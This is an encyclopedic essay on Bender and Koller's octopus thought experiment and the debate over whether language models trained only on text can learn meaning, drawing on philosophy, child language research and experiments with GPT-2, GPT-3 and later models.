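# Bender and Koller's octopus test: can a language model learn meaning from text alone?

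## What Bender and Koller argued and how they defined meaning

The octopus test is a thought experiment in computational linguistics about whether a computer can learn what language means from text alone. It comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a July 2020 position paper by Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany. Bender and Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable, studies the messages between two people and then impersonates one of them. The story illustrates their thesis that a system trained only on the outward form of language has no way to learn meaning.

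The thesis is about language models, which Bender and Koller define as systems trained only to predict strings of characters or words. Two were prominent at the time. Google's BERT, introduced in October 2018, learned mainly by filling in masked words in a text. OpenAI's GPT-2, introduced in 2019, learned by predicting the next word. Such models were setting records on the field's standardized tests, including some that seemed to require understanding meaning.

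Bender and Koller objected to the words people used to describe this success. BERT's developers wrote of training "a model that understands sentence relationships". Other researchers credited BERT with "machine comprehension", or praised the ability of such models to "recall factual knowledge". A business website said that BERT helped Google's algorithm "better understand how human beings communicate". Bender and Koller argued that if these words meant what they mean for people, the claims were grossly overstated, and if they were technical terms, they needed to be defined.

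There was already some evidence that high scores could mislead. In 2019, Niven and Kao found that BERT's surprisingly good results on a test of argument comprehension fell to chance when they added negated versions of the test items, so that particular words no longer hinted at the right answer. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT relied on overlaps in wording to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and that it did worse than chance on items built to defeat that shortcut. These findings covered one model on two tests, but Bender and Koller wanted a conclusion that would hold for every model trained only on text, whatever its size.

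### A Twitter argument and its aftermath

In *What we can do with what we know about how language works* (2024), Bender traces the paper to the claims of "understanding" that followed BERT's release. Researchers on Twitter were already debating in the summer of 2018, before that release, whether a model that sees only raw text could learn the meaning of a sentence. Sebastian Ruder reported the debate in his newsletter *Learning Meaning in NLP, Recurrence in NNs, Q&A with Yoshua Bengio*. He argued that predicting text gives "a non-zero signal" for meaning, but that a fuller notion of meaning needs stronger assumptions built into the model.

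In an oral history of the field that Quanta Magazine published in 2025, Bender recalled "unending arguments on Twitter", including one about using BERT to fill in the redacted parts of the Mueller report. Koller proposed that they write a peer-reviewed version to end the arguments, but Bender said it did not end them.

Bender and Koller won the award for best theme paper at the 2020 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose theme was taking stock of the field. Sam Bowman, then at New York University and one of the people Bender and Koller thank in the paper for discussions, told Quanta that he took the message to be "there's nothing to see here", and that it was "quite divisive". Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's university, wrote a paper-length reply, *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He now calls it a "takedown" and describes himself as "eviscerating"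 the argument with a smile. In the essay, though, he attacks the octopus test as a test but defends much of what Bender and Koller wanted from it.

OpenAI's release of GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, intensified the dispute a month before the conference. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, describes teaching the dispute to undergraduates together with the counterarguments. Bender (2026) restates the argument in the same terms in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture given in February of that year.

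### Form, intent and meaning

Bender and Koller's argument depends on a few definitions. Form is any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or, in signed languages, the hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, such as passing on information, getting somebody to do something or being sociable. Intents concern something outside language, which can be physical but can also be a bank account, a computer file system or a world that exists only in the speaker's mind.

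Meaning connects the two. Let E be the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. The product E × I contains every possible pairing of an expression with an intent, most of them absurd. Meaning is the relation

M ⊆ E × I,

which keeps only the pairs (e, i) where people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand is to recover i from e. One expression can serve many intents, so the listener needs more than M to find the right one. The slides for the authors' conference talk, which survive in the University of Washington's *Linguistic semantics and NLP*, accordingly add that the listener does this "in a context".

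Linguists distinguish the intent behind an utterance from its standing (or conventional) meaning, which is what an expression contributes in every context of use. If S is the set of standing meanings, a language such as English supplies a second relation,

C ⊆ E × S,

which pairs each expression with its standing meaning or meanings. Bender and Koller do not choose among the theories of what a standing meaning is. They ask only that it have an interpretation, for instance a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. This makes C, like M, a link to something outside language, and philosophers who locate meaning in the relations between words would refuse the requirement.

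Suppose someone in a stuffy office says "Open the window!" to a colleague sitting by the window. The speaker's intent, i, is for the colleague to let in fresh air. To convey it, the speaker picks an English expression e whose standing meaning s suits that purpose. Here s is roughly a request that the person addressed make some window open. The colleague hears e and, knowing English, reconstructs s. But s doesn't specify which window, who should act or what the speaker wants. The colleague infers these from the room, the heat and a guess about the speaker's state of mind, and so arrives at i. If a language teacher says the same sentence to a class and waits for a translation, i is different even though s is the same.

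The second step can require a lot of inference. The paper borrows an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who advised never inviting "two China trips" to the same party. The listener has to work out that a China trip is a person just back from China. In the 2026 lecture, Bender gives the example of someone who wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other person answers yes, but can still deny having recommended the umbrella.

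A language model in the paper's sense receives only e, the linguistic expression. In an interview for the podcast Gradient Dissent, *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, Bender separated the word as a sequence of characters from the word as a pairing of form and meaning. Fluent readers find the two hard to distinguish, so Bender suggested thinking of a language they don't speak.

### Two claims

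The learning claim is the paper's main thesis. It has three premises:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. No learner can recover that relation from expressions alone.

It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning. This conclusion applies to both relations, M and C, so a critic cannot avoid it by defining meaning as what words conventionally mean instead of what speakers intend.

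The paper presents its first premise as a working definition of meaning, so someone who defines the word differently can accept the whole argument without changing their own view. The second premise is true by the paper's definition of a language model, which narrows the argument's scope. Bender and Koller exempt systems that also learn from photographs, from records of whether a conversation succeeded, or from reading tests whose answers specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. Most products now sold as language models have had training beyond string prediction, so the argument would need to be extended to cover them.

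The argument therefore depends on premise 3, which does not follow from the other two. Learners often infer things that their data do not contain. For example, astronomers worked out the position of Neptune from the motion of Uranus before anyone had identified it through a telescope. Bender and Koller need the stronger claim that text contains too little information about the relation for a learner to infer it. They support this claim with the octopus and with two smaller examples, about Java programs and unlabelled photographs. They also hold that the amount of text makes no difference. They grant that BERT has "probably learned something about meaning", in the way that grammar and similarity between words capture something about it, and they call this a reflection of meaning. Most of their critics have focused on how complete such a reflection can become.

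Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect its utterances to the world. In the conference chat, which Michael quotes, Koller similarly wrote that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" that the system did not learn meaning.

Neither claim entails the other. Even if the learning claim is true, a system without meaning might converse so well that nobody ever noticed. Ruling this out requires a further premise, that nothing can keep up an open-ended conversation without the meaning relation. To support it, Bender and Koller argue that people constantly form new intents, so a system without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response. That doesn't follow, because a system can also generalize from patterns to sentences it has never seen. Bender and Koller also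 accept that a system might succeed without meaning. They discuss translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs, and say that if these became as accurate as ordinary systems, it would show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

Even if the behavioural claim is true and every such system eventually fails the test, the cause could be something other than missing meaning. In the octopus story, the decisive moment is a request for help in an emergency. Bender and Koller say that answering it takes reasoning and creative thinking as well as a mapping from words to things. A fluent English speaker with no practical sense might also answer badly.

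A conversation that goes well is therefore evidence against the prediction. It removes one illustration of the claim about learning but doesn't refute that claim. Bender said in the chat that the point "isn't really whether O could fool A", where O is the octopus and A is the person it deceives. For Bender, the purpose of the story was to show what the octopus's input lacks. Michael accepts this reading and adds that the prediction is very weak as it stands, because no finite number of passes can refute the prediction that a system will fail some test at some time.

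### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

The paper has two well-known precursors. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who speaks no Chinese in a room full of rule books. Questions in Chinese come in, the person follows the rules for matching symbols with symbols, and sensible Chinese answers go out. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle held that nothing inside it does. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) takes the moral to be that manipulating syntax is not enough for a system to acquire meaning.

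In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned this into what he called the symbol grounding problem: how can symbols mean something to the system that uses them? *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes his view that their interpretation should not be "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad's example was a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never reaches the things the words stand for.

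Bender and Koller apply Harnad's problem more widely than he did. Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad aimed only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate explicit symbols by explicit rules, whereas Searle's target included neural networks, such as BERT and GPT-2. These models also learn from much more than a dictionary, since their text includes stories, quarrels, instructions and reports of what people saw. A separate argument is needed to establish whether a model trained on such text still only connects symbols to other symbols, without reaching their meaning.

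More importantly, Bender and Koller ask where the system's rules come from, which Searle does not. He assumes from the start that the room behaves perfectly and asks whether understanding accompanies that behaviour. Nobody in his story learns anything, and his account allows that people who knew Chinese wrote the rule books. In the systems Bender and Koller criticize, both the finished system and the process that builds it have access only to form. Michael draws much the same contrast, arguing that if a learning process is to produce the room, something in its training data must supply the meaning. Bender and Koller also predict that the system's behaviour will visibly break down, so a good enough conversation could be evidence against their argument, though not against Searle's.

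Bender and Koller are wary of casual tests of whether a system understands language, because people readily attribute understanding to it. People formed attachments to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, even when they knew it was a program. Bender and Koller argue that a reader who knows English supplies the standing meaning of a text, then guesses at an intent, whether or not the source of the text could have one.

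### What children need

Bender and Koller use research on language acquisition to answer a popular objection to their argument, that children learn to speak just by listening and so machines might too. Their best-known example is an experiment with Mandarin. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tested how short exposure to a foreign language affects infants' hearing of its sounds. Kuhl (2007), in *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?*, describes the design. Nine-month-old American infants spent twelve sessions, over four to five weeks, with Mandarin speakers who read to them and played with toys. Afterwards they were as good as infants in Taiwan at distinguishing two Mandarin sounds that English does not use. Infants who met the same speakers only through television or audio recordings did no better than a control group that had heard only English.

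The experiment tested speech sounds, so it isn't direct evidence about how children learn the meanings of words. For that, Bender and Koller cite Dare Baldwin's work on joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new label from an adult who was looking at the object with them, but not from a voice behind a screen.

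Later work complicates this. Bannard and Tomasello (2012), in *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, repeated the comparison with 32 German two-year-olds and measured learning by where the children pointed and where they looked. When asked to point, the children chose the right toy 64 percent of the time if the adult playing with them had named it, and 48 percent of the time, about chance, if a hidden speaker had. But in both conditions they looked more at the right toy when they heard the word, so they had formed some association without joint attention, even if they could not use it to answer a request. *Developmental Relationships Between Early Vocabulary Acquisition, Joint Attention and Parental Supportive Behaviors* (2025) cites a recent review in which most studies found no link between joint attention and vocabulary size.

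Adults in some communities rarely speak to infants. For *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) worked with a Tseltal Maya community in southern Mexico, where by one estimate children under three hear less than four minutes an hour of speech addressed to them and 21 minutes addressed to others. The infants, about eleven months old on average, still recognized common nouns. They also recognized respectful greetings that adults never address to infants, which they could only have learned by overhearing. This weakens the view that children must be spoken to in order to learn words. It does little to support the view that form is enough, because these infants ride in slings on their mothers' backs and can see at least some of what people are talking about.

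The evidence does refute the popular reply, since none of these children learned words from sound alone. Bender and Koller go further, arguing that because children need more than form to learn meaning, researchers should expect the same of machines. But how children learn does not settle what a different learner could do with the same data. In the Mandarin experiment, according to Kuhl, the statistical cues in the sound were identical in the live, televised and audio-only sessions. The infants who watched television had the information but did not use it, perhaps because, as Kuhl suggests, a screen held their attention less well than a person. Premise 3 is that the information is missing from the data, so the infants' failure to learn from data that contained it cannot support the premise.

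## The octopus test, and what language models can now do

Bender and Koller support premise 3, that no learner can recover meaning from expressions alone, mainly with a thought experiment. A and B, two fluent speakers of English, live alone on separate islands. They find telegraphs left by earlier visitors and start messaging each other through an undersea cable. An octopus that cannot see either island taps the cable. It knows no English at first, but it is hyper-intelligent and very good at detecting statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict B's replies accurately, and it notices which words appear in similar contexts and can often replace one another. Eventually it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Whether A notices depends on what she talks about.

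### Small talk, a catapult and a bear

Bender and Koller think the octopus could pass as B when A sends the kind of trivial news the two have exchanged on many evenings. The octopus has never eaten a coconut or watched a sunset, but A sends these messages mostly for company. A coherent reply in B's usual style is enough for that, and she has no reason to check it against anything on B's island.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed building instructions and asks how B's attempt went and how to improve the design. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refer to, so it couldn't follow the instructions even if it could build things underwater. It can only look for earlier messages with similar wording, perhaps about mangoes and nails, and reuse what B said then. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" and A may well be satisfied with that.

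A reads the message the way Bender and Koller think any reader of English does. She supplies its standing meaning and then guesses at the sender's intent. Because she thinks the sender is B, she concludes that B has read the instructions, likes the design and means to praise it. The message had no such intent behind it, and A made sense of it by herself.

This explains how the deception could work, but A would interpret a real reply in the same way. If B had been bored, skimmed the instructions and typed the same four words, A would have credited B with the same enthusiasm. Her sense of a meaningful exchange can't show whether the octopus understands.

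Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller say that the octopus has no idea what A means and that she would discover the deception, unless the bear ate her first. A vague, encouraging reply might still fool her for a moment, but she now needs one that works when she acts on it.

Like the octopus, B can't see the bear or the sticks. Both receive the same text, and B's only advantage is having handled sticks and perhaps run from animals before. The outcome therefore depends on whether text about sticks and animals could have taught the octopus enough to give the same advice. Premise 3 is supposed to settle this, so a reader who doubts the premise will also doubt that the octopus must fail.

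### The trials with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Bender and Koller also tried the emergency on a real system, GPT-2. They gave it a prompt in which someone who is being chased by a bear and has only sticks asks what to do, and they printed five completions without selecting among them. None was helpful. They did the same with "Three plus five equals", and none of the five completions gave the right answer. Their explanation was that GPT-2 does not know the meaning of its sentences and so "cannot ground them in reality". They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

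In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael objects that these trials differ from the story in an important way. The octopus learns to predict B's replies and is then tested on producing them. GPT-2, however, learned to continue web pages, where "three plus five equals" might not be followed by "eight" because the words could be setting up a joke or an exercise. People also tend to write down what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows, so "pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". A model that predicts text well will reproduce this bias, whatever else it has learned. A wrong completion may therefore mean only that the right answer was not the most likely continuation of the prompt.

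GPT-3's results in 2020 support this objection. The model has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and, like GPT-2, learned by predicting text. When its developers asked it to add two two-digit numbers without giving examples, it was right 77 percent of the time. When they put solved sums before the question, it was right every time. For three-digit numbers, the examples raised the score from 34 to 80 percent. The examples changed only the prompt, not the model's parameters, so many of the errors without them were due to how the question was asked.

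The prediction about "any pure LM" was therefore already wrong when the conference took place. Size also mattered, although Bender and Koller had meant their conclusion to hold at any scale. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right only about half the time.

More recent models trained on text prediction can do much more than single sums. In 2025, Alibaba's largest Qwen3 base model, which had not yet been trained for conversation, solved about 94 percent of a standard set of multi-step school word problems. Those problems had been online since 2021, so the model may have recalled some of the answers. Its training data also included a great deal of text written by earlier models, some of which had received further training. It still counts as a language model in Bender and Koller's sense because it was trained only on strings, whether they came from a person who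 can see or a program trained on photographs. The strongest systems of 2026 can do research-level mathematics, but they have also had other kinds of training, so they do not test the prediction.

Bender and Koller chose the sum because they regard arithmetic as a world outside language that a learner must connect words to. If that is right, GPT-3, which had seen only strings, connected "forty-eight plus seventy-six" to that world well enough to add. They could reply that GPT-3 produced the right symbols without connecting them to numbers, but then GPT-2's failure to produce them was not evidence that it lacked this connection.

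The evidence about the bear is weaker. The blogger Gwern Branwen reran several of the paper's prompts on GPT-3 in 2020. In *GPT 3*, Branwen describes the model as a "raw model, with zero finetuning", so it fits the paper's definition of a language model. According to Michael, GPT-3 answered the arithmetic questions correctly and, "with some cajoling", gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

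Michael was not impressed by the advice. Branwen had to design the prompt carefully to get it, which would be very hard for A to do while running. And GPT-3 had almost certainly read official guidance on bears, so it may have been recalling advice, whereas B was supposed to invent a solution. Such guidance is easy to find. For example, *Bibliography (168)*, a list of the links in Branwen's essay, includes pages titled "Staying Safe Around Bears" and "Bear Attacks".

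The complaint about recall is stronger than the one about prompting. Michael's own argument about web pages implies that a model that needs a carefully built prompt may have the relevant ability and lack only a clear request. But giving stock advice about bears is different from designing a weapon out of the particular sticks A is holding, and the rerun tested only the advice.

### Is it a test at all?

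Michael, like Bender, thinks the story shows what the octopus's input lacks, and he calls it "illustrative, not diagnostic". At the conference, people asked what would happen if B had never heard of bears, and whether real people aren't sometimes vague and unhelpful too. Michael grants that B might often reply in ways the octopus could imitate. He wants readers to ask why B replies that way.

If the octopus story is read as an illustration, no score on the bear prompt can count against Bender and Koller's view. But the story also gives their critics no reason to change their minds. The critics already agree that coconuts and bears were missing from the octopus's input. They deny that a learner needs to encounter such things to work out what the words mean.

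The behavioural claim does predict a failure. Michael suggests that a fairer test would stay closer to what the model has learned to do. GPT-3's developers had run such a test, asking people to tell its news articles from human ones. The readers were right 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Michael calls this test fair but very weak. The readers could not ask the writer anything, whereas A can keep asking questions for as long as she likes, about things that have just happened.

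Dismissing every success is also risky. In 2015 Michael attended a panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences where the answer depends on common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who helped propose the test, what to conclude if a statistical learner passed. She answered that "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". She was right. Researchers later found unintended clues in the questions, and systems that still failed other tests of understanding scored above 90 percent. But Michael points out that no evidence could ever persuade someone who always gives this answer. Morgenstern's suspicion was justified because researchers found the clues, and anyone who discounts GPT-3's arithmetic needs to find similar evidence.

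Bender has continued to discount correct answers. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. As a claim about how often models are right, this is wrong, since random guessing would solve about 1 in 200 two-digit addition problems and GPT-3 solved them all.

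Michael makes a related but better argument about facts. A model trained on text learns what appears in encyclopedias and the news, what schools teach and what people commonly believe. These sources largely agree with the truth and with one another, but they sometimes conflict, and nothing in the training identifies which statements are true. If a model's answers are true because likely text is usually true, they will be reliable on well-covered subjects and can fail without warning elsewhere. That is a serious reason not to rely on them, but it is far from showing that they are true only by chance.

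### More islanders, or more memory

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, the philosopher Gubelmann (2024) changes the story by adding more islanders, who use the cable to discuss how to defend themselves against bears. The octopus can now learn what people say in such an emergency, so it has something useful to send when A asks for help. In the original story, it failed only because it lacked data.

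The change is effective because the original octopus has never met a bear and has also read very little, only two people's messages, in which bears had apparently never come up. Bender and Koller blame its failure on never having met a bear, but the lack of reading would be enough to explain it. A human reader who had never come across the subject would also do badly. Gubelmann's version separates the two explanations by supplying the text without any bears. It does not show that the larger octopus knows what a bear is. If the octopus has learned only which replies follow which messages, it can give A good advice without being able to pick out a bear from a row of animals. This matters less than it seems to on Gubelmann's theory of meaning, but the extended story itself counts only against the behavioural claim.

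Bender and Koller argue that more data would not be enough, because new communicative intents never stop arising and no stock of memorized replies could cover them all. They accept that a system with such a stock might score well on benchmarks, where nobody expects perfection, but they don't accept that it would understand language as people do.

That would be decisive against a system that could only look things up, and some systems do partly work this way. Michael mentions a model by Khandelwal and colleagues that predicts text better by searching a store of earlier text for similar passages. But the octopus was never limited to lookup, since Bender and Koller let it learn which words can replace one another. That already allows it to generalize, much as a child who learns to carry can do infinitely many sums without memorizing the answers.

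GPT-3's arithmetic gives some idea of how far such generalization went in 2020. Its developers searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found 17. GPT-3 solved 80 percent of such problems, so it cannot have been looking most of them up. It also often forgot to carry a one, an error typical of someone who is calculating. But its score fell to about 26 percent for four-digit numbers and 9 percent for five-digit ones, a much steeper drop than longer sums would cause in someone who had mastered the method. GPT-3 seems to have learned something between a list of answers and a rule for adding.

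Bender and Koller can still argue that conversation is harder than arithmetic, because no short rule covers everything A might need. In Michael's reworking of their position, meaning is what the octopus needs to generalize correctly, so recalled answers are irrelevant. On this view, the right experiment would control what a learner reads and test the learner on what was left out. This is difficult when the training text is a large part of the web, because few people can say with confidence what it leaves out.

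He also raises a worry about cause and effect. Suppose that every animal mentioned on the cable so far has been a goat, and that B's advice has always been to shout and wave. The octopus may learn to recommend shouting for any animal. B knows why it works on goats, and can see that it might not work on a bear. Statisticians have long known that correlations alone are often not enough to identify causes, and a learner that only listens cannot run an experiment to find out. But the difficulty depends on what the messages contain. If A and B also wrote about why goats run away, or about a time when shouting failed, the octopus would have evidence about the cause. People often write about such things, and a model trained on the web has read far more about them than the octopus could learn from two islanders.

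### Which systems the argument covers

All of this concerns systems that fit premise 2, whose training data contain only expressions. Most people now use systems that don't fit it, because developers also train them on images, adjust them according to human ratings of their answers, and have them write programs and learn from what happens when the programs run.

Each of these resembles something that Bender and Koller exempted from their argument. A captioned image pairs an expression with something outside language, like the photographs they exempted. A rating is more like a record of whether a conversation succeeded, because the person had some purpose in asking and prefers the answer that serves it better. When a program runs, the computer's behaviour is something outside the program's text, and the learner can use it to find out whether the program had the intended effect.

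How well a current chatbot handles the bear emergency therefore neither refutes nor confirms the 2020 paper. Bowman (2021) made a related point in *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*, warning researchers not to use Bender and Koller's argument to predict what systems will be able to do. The warning was sensible even for pure language models, since the prediction about arithmetic had failed, and it has become more so as developers have added other kinds of training.

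The name "language model" makes this easy to overlook. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses "large language models" for "synthetic media generating machines" that produce text, a group that also includes image and video generators. That term classifies systems by their output, whereas the octopus argument classifies them by their training data. A chatbot trained partly on photographs therefore belongs to the 2026 category but doesn't meet the 2020 definition.

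A system exempt from the argument does not necessarily understand anything, and added training on ratings provides very little link to the world. A person who chooses the better of two answers supplies at most one bit of information, so a million choices supply at most 125 kilobytes, about as much as a short book. The same system can have learned from trillions of words of text. If a chatbot adjusted only by ratings does grasp what its words mean, it must have got nearly all of what it needed from the text.

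## Whether text alone carries enough information to recover meaning

Premise 3 says that no learner can recover meaning from expressions alone. The octopus is a poor test of this because it has read so little. Bender and Koller also give two stricter examples, in which the learner has unlimited data and lacks only the connection between expressions and their meanings.

In one of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a language model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. It has no compiler and no separate record of what any program does when it runs. Someone then asks it to run a program and report the output. They consider this impossible, because the form of a program contains no information about how to execute it.

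In the other, a model learns from English text and a huge collection of photographs without captions. It then gets a photograph and a question such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Its training data include many pictures of dogs and a great deal of text about them, but never pair the word "dog" with a picture of one.

### Unit tests

The code on GitHub includes unit tests, in which programmers check that other parts of a program work. Suppose a file defines f(x) as x * x, and a test further down contains the line

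assertEquals(f(3), 9)

The test fails unless the two values are equal. People mostly share code that passes its tests, so the 9 is nearly always correct. If a model has to predict the 9 without seeing it, knowing which numbers are common in code helps very little. The reliable method is to look up f, substitute 3 for x and multiply, so predicting the text on this line amounts to computing f.

The model also has to learn what the asterisk does. From this line alone, it could mean "add the two numbers, then add three". A test showing that f(4) is 16 rules that out, and over millions of tests very little except multiplication fits. JUnit, the usual tool for testing Java, puts the expected answer first, so a model that reads from left to right would often see the answer before the function call. But other tools use the order shown here, and a model like BERT can fill a gap anywhere in the line.

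Bender and Koller had heard this objection before they published. They grant that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to identify and interpret the tests. It would then have partial grounding as well as form.

In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael answers that the developer doesn't have to do this, because tests already appear in the text that the model learns to predict. The model has to learn that the value after the comma depends almost entirely on f and its input, and a general tendency to look for such regularities would be enough. Every learning system has some tendencies of this sort, so if they count as grounding, no learner is ungrounded and the learning claim applies to nothing. Michael also finds clues outside the tests. For example, programmers look up list items by whole numbers within the list's length,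 which is evidence about how arithmetic works in the language.

Results from later models support his view. In 2024, Gu and colleagues published CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions, each with an assertion the model must complete. Meta's Code Llama, a 34-billion-parameter model trained to predict code and other text, got more than 40 percent right. Its training text included English explanations of code, so this is not quite Bender and Koller's experiment, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that text contains nothing about execution.

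Michael's own reservation is that programmers choose which cases to test, so a learner may be unable to separate their habits from the rules of the language. In Java, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives a large negative number, because the result doesn't fit in the space reserved for it. If everyone tested addition only on small numbers, a learner could reasonably conclude that Java adds the way people do.

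### Hidden states and the word "lavender"

A learner that works out Java from unit tests infers something hidden from its effects, as astronomers did with Neptune. As a general example, Michael gives the hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen state changes over time and influences what an observer sees.

A hypothetical clerk in a basement notes each morning whether the doorman has an umbrella. Umbrella days come in runs. From a long record, the clerk can infer that something outside switches between two states, how long each tends to last and how likely an umbrella is in each. But if the clerk doesn't know what umbrellas are for, he can't tell from the record which state is the wet one. One glance out of the window would supply that missing bit of information. The rest comes from the record, although, as Michael notes, the clerk needs to assume from the start that hidden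 states of this kind exist.

He applies the idea to colour. Suppose the octopus has worked out where every colour word lies on three scales, from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what these six words refer to. It follows the cable ashore, meets A and asks her to show it what they mean. After six demonstrations it can pick out lavender, which she has never shown it, because it already knew where lavender lies on each scale.

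Michael says the octopus learned the meaning of "lavender" "partly underwater, and partly on land". He adds that the order should make no difference to a sufficiently intelligent learner. Someone who knows what light and warm colours look like can learn a new colour word from a description in a book. The octopus received the same information in the opposite order, getting the description before it saw the colours.

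Bender conceded part of this in the conference chat, saying that a "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could in principle "get a long ways". This makes premise 3 a much weaker claim. Text still lacks the six demonstrations, so the octopus could not have picked out lavender without leaving the water. But if text lacks only a few demonstrations, it contained most of what the octopus needed.

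The example assumes that people's writing puts the colour words in the right order, but people don't write about colours evenly. For example, "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana" (*Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, 2025). Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, checked the assumption on BERT and two similar models. They compared the differences in the models' internal activity between colour words with the differences people see between the colours. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the match they found as modest but statistically significant.

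Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, then tried something close to Michael's story on GPT-3 and four versions of GPT-2. They represented each colour by its RGB code, three numbers that specify how much red, green and blue a screen mixes. A prompt paired 60 to 70 codes, from a set of 367, with their names and ended with a new code for the model to name.

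The web is full of tables of RGB codes, so GPT-3 might have memorized the answers. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space. "Red" now went with the code of some other colour, and all the other names moved with it, so the relations between colours stayed the same but the published tables no longer helped. In a further version they shuffled the names at random, which destroyed the relations too. They ran similar tests with compass directions on a grid of zeros, where a single 1 marked the direction. GPT-3's first answer was right this often:

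| What the prompt left out | Original | Rotated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours chosen at random | 42% | 41% | 14% |
| Whole regions of the colour space | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| One side of the compass | 30% | 29% | 8% |

Rotation had almost no effect on GPT-3's performance, but shuffling reduced it a lot, as one would expect if the model was using relations between words that it had learned from text. The GPT-2 models did poorly throughout.

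The scores for colour are somewhat generous. Patel and Pavlick accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red", and their prompts always included the six primary and secondary colours, so a model could earn points by naming the nearest of these. When they required the exact name, GPT-3 scored 19 percent in the original world and about the same in the rotated one, against 8 percent or less after shuffling. The effect remains, but GPT-3 fell far short of Michael's octopus, which needed six demonstrations rather than 60. The prompts also gave colours as RGB codes, which are text, so GPT-3 was not shown the colours themselves.

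*Extracting Conceptual Spaces* reports that more recent models also do well on taste, touch, smell and sound. Its results for any models that had training beyond text prediction are a less clean test of premise 3.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes another experiment, with fewer demonstrations, by Aho and colleagues. They gave a program a small set of known words with matching images, then two new words and two new images. The program chose the pairing in which each new word resembled the known words in the same way that its image resembled the known images. It was right roughly 80 percent of the time with about 21 known concepts and about 90 percent with 83, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did better when the known concepts came in the order children usually learn them.

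### What a learner can get from assertions

Experiments like these leave open what an ideal learner could do with unlimited text. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied this mathematically, starting from the unit-test objection. In their model, an assertion tells the learner whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ, where κ is the text on either side of it. The learner may ask about any e, e′ and κ, and it gets the answer 1 if

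⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧

and 0 otherwise. This is generous, because real code contains only the assertions that programmers happened to write.

The learner's task is to emulate the language, which means representing expressions so that, in every context where two of them are valid, a program can tell from their representations whether they have the same value. The learner doesn't need to know what the values are.

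Merrill and colleagues prove that meaning can be recovered from text alone if a language is strongly transparent, meaning each expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Sums of whole numbers are an example, since 2+6 is 8 in any longer sum. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each equals the expression being represented. It stops at the first that does and uses that string's position in the order as the representation. For both 2+2 and 3+1 it would stop at the string 4, so both get the same number. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the expression itself.

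Java and Python are not strongly transparent, because a variable such as x can have different values in different places. English isn't either, because it has pronouns. The learner's task can be impossible for languages like these. To prove this, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages from Python in which M stands for a fixed number m, which may be infinite. Each program contains a number n and a function, leq(), that checks whether n is less than M. The learner doesn't know m and must work out when leq() has the same value as True.

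Suppose m is infinite. The learner gets the answer "same" for every n it tries, but it has to stop somewhere, say at n = 1,000. It would have received the same answers if m had been 1,001, in which case leq() would be false for 1,001 and everything above. Wherever the learner stops, it can't rule out a larger finite m. The problem is therefore uncomputable, meaning that no program can solve it correctly in every case and always finish.

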